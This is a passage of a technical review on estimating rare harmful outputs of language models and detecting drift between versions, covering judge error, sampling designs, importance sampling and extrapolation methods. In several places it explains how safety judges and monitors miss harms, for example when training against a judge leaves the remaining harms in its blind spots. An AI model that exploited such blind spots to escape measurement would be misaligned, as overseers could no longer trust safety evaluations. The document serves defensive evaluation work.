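Bowyer and colleagues find Fisher's test too cautious, especially in small samples, and recommend a Bayesian comparison. It first assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updates on the observed counts and calculates the probability that one version's rate is higher. For five events against none, that probability is 98.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, so evaluators would report a change using the Bayesian method but not using Fisher's test. The starting assumption is odd for events expected to be rare. It has the same effect as adding one severe and one harmless output to each version's results, which matters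 when the real counts are zero and five. Because the two methods can disagree in borderline cases, evaluators should pick one before they see the results.

### Outputs that are not independent

All these calculations treat each output as independent evidence. But outputs often come in groups, such as several answers to one prompt, answers to paraphrases of one question, or turns in one conversation, and outputs in the same group tend to be similar. If a model has accepted a user's delusion in one turn, it will probably do so again in the next.

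Survey statisticians measure the cost of grouping with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of outputs in each group. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if outputs in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Multiplying the required sample by the design effect corrects for the grouping. With ten turns per conversation and a ρ of 0.5, an evaluator needs 5.5 times as many turns.

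In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this correction on school maths problems generated from templates. When a small open model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The estimated ρ was 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

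Ordinary error bars did not reveal the problem. They stayed 13 to 14 points wide in both cases, even though the share of 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of group. Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository. Miller found that correcting for grouping tripled the standard errors on one reading test but increased them by only 10% on another. In Kaplan's drift tests, similarity among paraphrases raised the variance of a comparison by up to three times. Kaplan also argues that a set of eight questions that Betley and colleagues used to study misalignment after narrow fine-tuning provides only eight independent units, however many replies a model gives.

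Qiu and Miller measured accuracy, where both right and wrong answers are common. For severe events, ρ depends on how unevenly the risk is spread over prompts. Specifically, ρ equals the variance of the per-prompt risks divided by r(1 − r), where r is the event rate.

Of the two hypothetical models from the first section, the concentrated one, whose severe outputs all come from one prompt, has a ρ of about 0.5. The diffuse one, whose risk is the same on every prompt, has a ρ of zero. With 20 outputs per prompt, the design effect is 10.5 for the concentrated model and 1 for the diffuse one. Sampling one prompt repeatedly is therefore as good as using new prompts if the risk is diffuse, but much worse if it is concentrated. An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which applies.

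The usual remedy is to calculate standard errors from whole groups, either with a formula that Miller recommends or by redrawing groups at random. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu redrew whole templates from a set of ten, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. For 40 coding tasks from a single repository, intervals calculated the same way never contained the true score.

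Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on tests with few sources. A developer could use results from old versions of a model to plan the test of a new one, although a handful of past severe events would give only a rough estimate of ρ.

The correction worked less well when Qiu scored each problem by the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of 76% to 85% on the most concentrated tests. The share of prompts with at least one harmful output in many attempts is the same kind of measure, so evaluators who report it should treat its error bars with similar caution.

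### Running both versions on the same prompts

Evaluators can reduce noise by giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference in results on each prompt. Miller recommends this pairing wherever possible, because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and that shared variation cancels out in the difference. For rare events, the benefit depends on whether the same prompts are risky for both versions and on how many outputs the evaluator samples per prompt.

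Suppose 1% of prompts are risky, and an update raises the chance of a severe output on each of them from 10% to 20%. The other prompts carry no risk. The overall rate of severe outputs then doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Miller's formula gives the following sample requirements.

| Design | Prompts per version | Outputs per version |
|---|---|---|
| One output per prompt, different prompts | 23,500 | 23,500 |
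| One output per prompt, same prompts | 20,400 | 20,400 |
| 20 outputs per prompt, different prompts | 4,870 | 97,300 |
| 20 outputs per prompt, same prompts | 1,760 | 35,200 |

With one output per prompt, pairing reduces the sample needed by only 13%, because most of the noise comes from whether a risky prompt produces a severe output on a single try. With 20 outputs per prompt, the reduction is 64%. Sampling many prompts once each still requires the fewest outputs, so repeated sampling makes sense mainly when new prompts are scarce or hard to produce. The last design relies on about 18 risky prompts, few enough that the normal approximation is unreliable again.

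If the risk were the same on every prompt, all four designs would need about 23,500 outputs and pairing would save nothing.

These figures assume that the evaluator wants to generalise to other prompts. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the rate rose on the test's own prompts can ignore the variation between prompts, and about 19,600 outputs would be enough. That result may not hold for the different prompts that users will send.

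Lowering the temperature also makes outputs less variable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. A lower temperature can even remove rare behaviour. A model that gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time may never do so at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word.

### Errors that larger samples do not remove

Sampling error shrinks as a test adds samples, but some other errors don't. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how much results depend on choices such as which model acts as judge and how the evaluator words the prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that took these choices into account, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times as large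 as the reported uncertainty.

More data made the conventional confidence intervals less reliable. They narrowed as the sample grew, while the error from the choice of judge and wording stayed the same, so they missed the true value more often. A test of two million outputs can have very narrow error bars and still produce a different result with another judge.

Messing's correction is probably too large for most drift comparisons. It covers the uncertainty in generalising to other judges, but a developer who uses the same judge for both versions only needs that judge to be consistent. Messing acknowledges that the corrected intervals are too wide when the panel of judges is fixed.

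Test conditions can also differ between versions. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A difference that large would hide any change in a rate of 1 in 1,000, and taking more outputs on the same two servers would not reduce the difference.

Kaplan recommends checking the error bars by testing the same version twice and comparing the results as if they came from two versions. In his self-interest tests, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. If the interval excludes zero much more often than that, the error bars are too narrow.

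He also argues that evaluators who find no change should report how large a change they could have missed. If two versions each produce no severe outputs in 10,000 samples, the new version's rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the old rate was 1 in 100,000, the evaluators could have missed a 30-fold increase.

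## How do judge errors distort a rare rate?

The sample sizes given so far are for a judge that makes no mistakes. Real judges miss some severe outputs and flag some that aren't severe. A judge's sensitivity is the share of severe outputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of all other outputs it flags. When severe outputs are rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than misses do, because almost every output is one the judge could wrongly flag.

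### The observed rate

If the true event rate is r, the sensitivity is s and the false-positive rate is f, the judge flags a share

q = r × s + (1 − r) × f

of all outputs. The first term is the severe outputs it catches, and the second is the harmless ones it flags by mistake.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe outputs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. As in the earlier example, an update raises the true rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Among a million outputs from the old version, the judge flags 9 of the 10 severe ones and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Among a million from the new version, it flags 90 of the 100 severe ones and about 1,000 others. The observed rate rises only from 0.101% to 0.109%, so a tenfold increase looks like an 8% increase.

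With these observed rates, the sample-size formula gives 2.5 million outputs per version, compared with 107,000 for a perfect judge. The table shows the results for other false-positive rates, with sensitivity still at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Observed rate, old version | Observed rate, new version | Share of old version's flags that are real | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
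| 0 | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 100% | 118,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0019% | 0.010% | 47% | 142,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.011% | 0.019% | 8% | 358,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.101% | 0.109% | 0.9% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.001% | 1.009% | 0.09% | 25 million |

Low sensitivity increases the required sample size much less than false alarms do. With a judge that missed half of all severe outputs but never raised a false alarm, an evaluation would need about 213,000 outputs per version.

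Social media platforms face the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the labelling model's false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the model's flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

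Showing that a judge's false-positive rate is low enough to measure a rare rate takes a lot of evidence. Kaplan checked a classifier on 200 medical questions, each with a correct and a harmful answer. The classifier labelled every correct answer safe and caught 77% of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% after no false alarms in 200 answers. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

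### Reviewing the flagged outputs

The simplest remedy is to have a cheap judge screen every output and a stricter judge or a person review the ones it flags. This takes little work because the flagged outputs are a small share of the total, even when there are many false positives. In the example, 118,000 outputs from each version would produce about 250 flags in total. If reviewers decided all 250 correctly, the evaluator could detect the tenfold rise with 118,000 outputs per version instead of 2.5 million.

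Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, 1 in 100,000 harmless outputs still counts as severe, which is as high as the old version's true rate. The evaluator would then need about 142,000 outputs per version. This calculation assumes the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an output the screen wrongly flagged than any other harmless output. If the screen and the reviewer are both language models, they may well share a weakness, such as mistaking a crime story for real instructions. The reviewer would then remove fewer false flags than its error rate suggests.

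The second stage can't recover what the screen missed. Sharma and colleagues ran a light screen over their 1.5 million Claude conversations that kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, then applied a stronger classifier validated against human labels. If that classifier also caught 90% of the relevant conversations that reached it, the combined sensitivity would be about 81%. It therefore makes sense for the screen to flag generously and for the reviewers to be strict. Even if the screen wrongly flagged 1% of outputs, it would pass on only about 1,200 of every 118,000.

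### Checking the unflagged outputs

Reviewing the outputs a judge flags shows how many severe outputs it caught. To estimate the total, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the outputs it did not flag and scale up the number of severe ones they find. If they check every flagged output and 1 in 100 of the others, each severe output in the unflagged sample counts as 100 in the estimate.

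Suppose the new version produces a million outputs, of which 100 are severe. The judge flags 90 of those, along with 1,000 outputs that aren't severe. Reviewers check all 1,090 flagged outputs and a random sample of 10,000 from the roughly 999,000 unflagged ones. About 90% of the time, the sample contains none of the ten severe outputs the judge missed, and the estimate is 90 severe outputs per million. When the sample contains one, the estimate is about 190.

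Finding one missed event in the sample of unflagged outputs therefore more than doubles the estimated rate. The sample adds a standard error of about 32 events per million, compared with about 9.5 from chance variation in the number of caught events. Even if the sample contains no missed events, by the rule of three there could still be about 300 per million.

Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily, including those that narrowly miss being flagged. Dobi and colleagues select items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. They then divide each item's contribution by that probability so that the estimate still represents all views. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. At a fixed labelling budget, using the risk score increased the share of violations in Pinterest's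 samples 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy.

Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting it by the score's fourth power produced an interval 2.9 times wider than that one. Violations with low scores then rarely entered the sample, and each one that did had a very large weight in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore check whether a few heavily weighted items account for most of a day's estimate.

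### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the observed-rate equation can be solved for the true rate:

r = (q − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, estimating their error rates from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled.

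For rare events, the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers. The old version's observed rate is 0.1009%, and subtracting a false-positive rate of 0.1000% leads to the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator instead estimates the false-positive rate at 0.098%, the corrected rate is more than three times the true rate, and if the estimate is 0.102%, the corrected rate is negative.

Estimating f precisely enough can take more human labels than measuring the event rate directly. To get a standard error of half the old version's true rate, people would have to label about 49 million harmless outputs to calibrate the judge, but only about 400,000 outputs to measure the rate without it.

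Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but correct it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. At that level the correction is small and fairly stable. In the running example, however, the false-positive rate is 99% of the old version's measured rate.

Prior knowledge about the judge can help when there are few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate less variable but adds a minor bias. For rare events, the range would have to be extremely narrow. If an evaluator knew only that the false-positive rate was between 0.05% and 0.15%, the old version's observed rate would be consistent with a true rate from zero to 57 in 100,000.

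### Certifying that a rate is below a tolerance

A developer may need to know only whether a failure rate is acceptably low. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance t, and certifies the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough.

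People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same sample, which gives estimates of s and f. The judge then labels a much larger set. A model exactly at the tolerance would have an observed rate of

t′ = f + (s − f)t.

The model passes if its observed rate is below t′ by a safety margin. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail, the margin is

1.645 × √( t′(1 − t′)/N + t²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

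where N is the number of outputs in the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the human-labelled sample. The three terms cover chance variation in the large set, uncertainty about the sensitivity and uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Only the first shrinks as the judge labels more outputs.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's replies. It kept the risk of false certification at about 5%. It was better than human labels alone at recognising models that deserved to pass when the judge was accurate, but worse when the judge was poor. A version given the judge's true error rates did better than every practical method, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap".

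They also derive the condition under which the judge helps at all. For a model whose failure rate is close to a low tolerance, it is approximately

(s − f)² > s(1 − s) + f/t.

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it helps only when the tolerance is above about 1 in 700. Below that, the evaluator learns more from the human labels alone than from using them to calibrate the judge.

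Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 and the model never fails. People could certify it by labelling about 30,000 outputs and finding no failures. The judge-assisted test would need about 330,000 human-labelled outputs to have a 50% chance of certifying it, however many outputs the judge labelled. In the simulations they plot, Feng and colleagues use a tolerance of 25%, where false positives matter much less. They warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact methods such as Clopper-Pearson bounds.

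### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human labels with many judge labels, but it doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's error rates. The estimate is

human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

If the judge flags a smaller share of the labelled sample than of the full set, the labelled sample probably contains too few severe outputs, so the method raises the rate estimated from the human labels. The number λ controls the size of the adjustment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the best λ approaches zero as the judge becomes less informative, so the method relies more on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's errors. According to *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*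 (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026), such estimates are at least as precise as those from the human labels alone when samples are large.

For rare events, the gain can be tiny. With the example judge, the best λ for the new version is about 0.08, and even unlimited judge labels would reduce the variance by only 7%, about as much as collecting 8% more human labels would. For the old version, the reduction is under 1%. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, the new version's variance would fall by 81%, which would otherwise take more than five times as many human labels.

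These figures assume that people label a random sample, so they spend nearly all their time confirming that harmless outputs are harmless. Checking flagged outputs is a much better use of their time, but they still need to check some unflagged ones to estimate the total rate.

Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered tests usually recognised more of the acceptable models than their own test did. They still favour estimating the judge's error rates because evaluators can then see what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one.

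### Do constant errors cancel out?

Tracking drift seems to avoid much of this difficulty, because it only requires a comparison. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions of a model. The observed-rate equation partly supports this. If s and f stay constant, the difference between the two observed rates is

(s − f) × (r₂ − r₁).

The false positives cancel out, and the example judge understates the true increase by only about 10%.

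The ratio of the two rates is still badly wrong, since a tenfold rise appears as an 8% rise. The judge also flags about 1,000 harmless outputs per million from each version, but the exact number varies by chance, and subtracting one count from the other does not remove that variation. The comparison therefore needs 2.5 million outputs per version even when the judge's error rates are constant.

A judge's error rates depend partly on the outputs it reads, so they can change between model versions even if the judge stays the same. If a new version discusses dangerous subjects more openly while still refusing to help, the judge may flag more harmless answers. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.108% would add as many flags as the tenfold rise in severe outputs.

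Fiedler found large differences of this kind between two models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw labels put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so both results were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

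Fiedler measures a judge's quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, the two judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind Qwen. Prediction-powered inference, using separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points.

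Maths is a more worrying case for anyone tracking drift, because the judges' quality did not differ detectably between the models, so a routine check for such differences would not have revealed the distortion. The models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but Gemma trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points in the raw labels, and again both intervals excluded zero.

These models come from different developers, and the judges were marking factual accuracy, not harm. Successive versions of one model probably write more alike, so the judge's error rates should differ less between them. But when the event is rare, even a difference of 0.01 percentage points in those error rates matters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that the accuracy of safety judges changes with the model they are judging. However, people labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged, so the study can't measure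 what that judge missed.

Kaplan's check, which compares two samples from the same version, can't detect this problem. Both samples contain the same kind of output, so the judge errs at the same rate on both, and the expected difference is zero however poor the judge is.

Kaplan acknowledges that the argument fails if a change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. A partial blind spot can also hide a change. If an update raises the true rate from 10 to 100 severe outputs per million, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 9% because the new harms are subtler, the judge catches 9 per million both before and after the update. Reviewing the flagged outputs would not reveal the rise.

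A developer could train a model to avoid outputs that a judge flags and then use the same judge to measure drift. The training removes harms that the judge detects, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it misses. Using a different judge, or having people review unflagged outputs, offers some protection.

### When the judge or the threshold changes

Replacing the judge between model versions can create apparent drift even if the model's behavior stays the same. If the old judge's false-positive rate is 0.1% and the new judge's is 0.2%, the observed rate roughly doubles. A new judge with a lower false-positive rate could also hide a real increase in severe outputs. The judge can change by accident, because it is often a commercial model that its provider may update.

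A small shift in the harm threshold can have the same effect, because borderline outputs usually far outnumber severe ones. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are borderline, and a slight rewording of the judge's instructions moves 1% of those over the threshold. This raises the measured rate by 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the old version's true rate in the example. Dobi and colleagues report that most of their labelling model's false positives are borderline items.

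Evaluators can separate a change in the judge from a change in the model by keeping the old version's outputs and running the new judge on them. Suppose the old judge flagged 0.10% of the old version's outputs and the new judge flags 0.20% of the new version's. If the new judge also flags 0.19% of the old version's outputs, nearly all of the apparent rise comes from the change of judge. The remaining 0.01 percentage points may reflect a change in the model, but only if the new judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

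Pinterest similarly records the versions of the policy, instructions and labelling model behind each result, keeps the model version fixed where possible, and periodically relabels old samples so that the figures stay comparable. When the measured rate jumps, its staff label the same items again and send the ones that most affect the rate to experts before accepting the rise as real. Williams and colleagues likewise propose choosing the graders before a model's release and using the same ones afterwards, though they note that these "may be imperfect".

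## How can a probability too small to count be estimated?

Each time the rate of severe outputs falls tenfold, counting them takes ten times as many samples. Several methods reduce that number by sampling where severe outputs are common and using the results to estimate the rate where they are rare. Nearly all of these methods need access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so developers can use them more easily than outside auditors can.

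### Sampling from a less safe variant

Take a single fixed prompt. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test, called the target, produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is severe and 0 if it isn't. The per-prompt risk is

p = Σ P(x) h(x),

where the sum runs over every possible output. Now suppose a less safe variant of the model produces x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

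p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's outputs, so an evaluator can estimate it by drawing k outputs from the variant, adding up the weights P(x)/Q(x) of the severe ones, and dividing by k. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and call the variant the proposal. A severe output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every severe output that the target can.

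Suppose the target produces a severe output once in 10,000 tries, the proposal does so half the time, and all severe outputs have the same weight. That weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 draws from the proposal, the evaluator expects 250 severe outputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. Estimating the probability equally precisely by counting severe outputs from the target would take about 5 million outputs, 10,000 times as many.

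### Why the saving shrinks

In practice, the weights are uneven. Suppose the target's severe outputs are of two kinds, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal produces A 49.9% of the time but B only 0.1% of the time, so each A has a weight of about 0.0001 and each B a weight of 0.05. In 61% of tests with 500 draws, no B appears and the estimate is about half the true risk. If one B appears, the estimate is about 1.5 times the true risk. The standard error is 71% of the true value. Counting would reach that precision with about 20,000 outputs, so the saving in outputs falls from 10,000-fold to 40-fold.

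In general, if a share s of the proposal's outputs are severe, the relative standard error after k draws is

√( ((1 + c²)/s − 1) / k ),

where c is the standard deviation of the severe outputs' weights divided by their mean.

Language models tend to have a large c because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1 + c² is roughly 2.7 for a reply of 100 tokens, 150 for 500 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens.

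An ideal proposal would produce only severe outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact probability. Evaluators normally can't sample from such a proposal, so they look for a practical substitute. Making a proposal less safe raises the share of severe outputs, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more uneven.

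Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. They can generate only the beginning of a reply with the proposal and the rest with the target, so the ratio for every later token is 1. They can also blend the two models' probabilities for each token. If the target supplies half of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed 2. To choose the settings, they run a rough round of importance sampling on a tenth of their prompts, then use the best proposal for all the prompts.

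### Tests on real models

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, described in the first section, shows why such a method is useful. For two other models in that experiment, drawing 10,000 samples per request instead of one also raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4.

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. Comparing two versions of one model with too few samples could likewise make the less safe version look safer.

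To test importance sampling, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal outputs per request with counts from 10,000 target outputs. Most estimates agreed well with the counts. They report that importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is much closer to the one in the uneven example than to the one in the ideal example.

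The counts are a weak benchmark for the lowest risks. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a count from 10,000 outputs averages one, so its standard error is as large as the risk itself. The comparison also leaves out requests with a count of zero, so it hardly tests the method below 1 in 10,000, where counting is least practical. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no feasible count could confirm. As the example with A and B shows, a proposal that rarely produces one kind of harm will usually give an estimate that is too low.

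The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, Angell and colleagues tested two models on 20 harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

Importance sampling does not remove the judge's errors, and one false positive can make an estimate far too high. In the equal-weight example, harmless outputs have a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged output among 500 adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times the true risk.

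The experiments cover single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and whole conversations by multiplying the ratios over all the text the model writes. Longer texts would probably make the weights more uneven and reduce the saving.

### Extrapolating between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a less safe variant of a target model to estimate how often the target complies with a harmful request. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method blends the two models' logits in a proportion α, where α = 0 is the less safe variant and α = 1 is the target. It measures how often the blend complies at values of α where compliance is common, then extends the trend to α = 1.

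The method relies on an experimental finding that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as α rises. Suppose the rate is 50% at α = 0.5, 5% at 0.6 and 0.5% at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of 1 in 200,000. An evaluator sampling from the target directly would need 600,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply.

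The procedure starts near the target, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the less safe variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten outputs at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then moves back towards the target, sampling up to 100 outputs at each step, until none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates.

A test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, used harmful requests that the model had not complied with in 100 tries. The task was to identify which of them it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

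The test also measured only how well each method ranked the requests. An estimator that overestimated every risk tenfold would have scored just as well, but someone tracking a rate needs to know its size. Extrapolation can easily get the size wrong. In the example above, a line that starts from the correct rate at α = 0.5 but has a slope 10% too shallow would give an estimate about three times too high. Sampling more outputs makes the estimated slope more precise but does not help if the true relationship bends beyond the last measured point.

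The method can also miss harms that are no more common in the less safe variant than in the target. Suppose that on some prompt, the target gives dangerous instructions once in a million tries and confirms a user's delusion once in 100,000. The variant gives dangerous instructions freely but confirms delusions no more often than the target does. Only the dangerous instructions become common along the path, so the extrapolated risk is about 1 in a million, while the true risk is 11 in a million.

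Importance sampling from the same variant would usually miss the delusions too, because they would appear only about once in 100,000 draws. But with enough draws its estimate would approach the true risk, while the extrapolation would stay wrong. This matters for value drift because an update can introduce a kind of harm that a variant built with older failures in mind does not show.

### When the prompt is rare

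Sampling many outputs for a known prompt works well when the risk is spread across many prompts. It helps little with the concentrated model in the first section, whose severe outputs all came from one prompt in 1,000, unless the evaluator already has that prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem of rare inputs, which they called low probability estimation. The model always chose its top-scoring token, so only the input was random.

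Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to get reference probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, usually too few for the model to produce the target token even once.

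One approach, importance sampling over inputs, draws strings from a distribution tilted towards those that make the chosen token more likely. It then weights each string by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the tilted one. Wu and Hilton tried a simple version that adjusts each position in the string separately, and a more flexible one that changes one token at a time in a random walk. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

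The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding an input that triggers the event. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Wu and Hilton's main version records the final activations for n random inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and calculates the share that would produce the chosen token. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over 4 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability near 1 in a billion.

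This recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together. If the two parts do this, the artificial activations would contain too few of the joint extremes that produce the rare token.

Both versions of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat guessing the same probability for every token. The simple version did better on the smaller models and the random-walk version on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, which an evaluator estimating an unknown probability would not have.

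### Splitting a rare event into stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling over inputs often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because it never found an input that triggered them. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate when an ordinary count is zero, but a failed search gives no such bound, since nobody knows how much of the risk lies in inputs that the search did not reach.

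They propose a form of multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. It needs a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to the event. Parulekar and Liu use the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, so the event occurs when the score s reaches 0. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

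If an event requires passing six levels in turn, and one in ten of the cases that reach each level passes it, the event has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, each estimated pass rate has a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the product of the six rates has a relative standard error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples, whereas counting occurrences of the event directly would take about 18.5 million for the same precision.

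The algorithm starts with a large group of samples, discards those below the first level and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would put a copy below the level, and repeats the process at the next level. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations, which can change by small amounts in any direction, while text changes only in whole tokens. This makes estimates of zero less common.

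The samples come from a distribution fitted to real activations, which treats each coordinate separately. It can therefore miss extreme values that occur together in several coordinates, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, to a mismatch between the tails of the fitted and real distributions.

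The best estimator depended on how heavily the scoring formula penalized guessing too low. Wu and Hilton's formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. Their activation extrapolation method tended to overestimate, so it beat multilevel splitting under that formula. Multilevel splitting did better on all three models under a formula that treats the two errors equally. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a score that has an adjustable penalty and stays finite when an estimate is zero.

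A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer an estimator that errs on the high side. For tracking drift, it matters more that the bias is constant, because a constant factor cancels when the evaluator divides one estimate by the other. The bias of activation extrapolation varied and was largest for the rarest events. Suppose it overestimates a probability of 1 in a billion tenfold and a probability of 1 in 100 million threefold. A tenfold rise from the first to the second would then look like a threefold rise.

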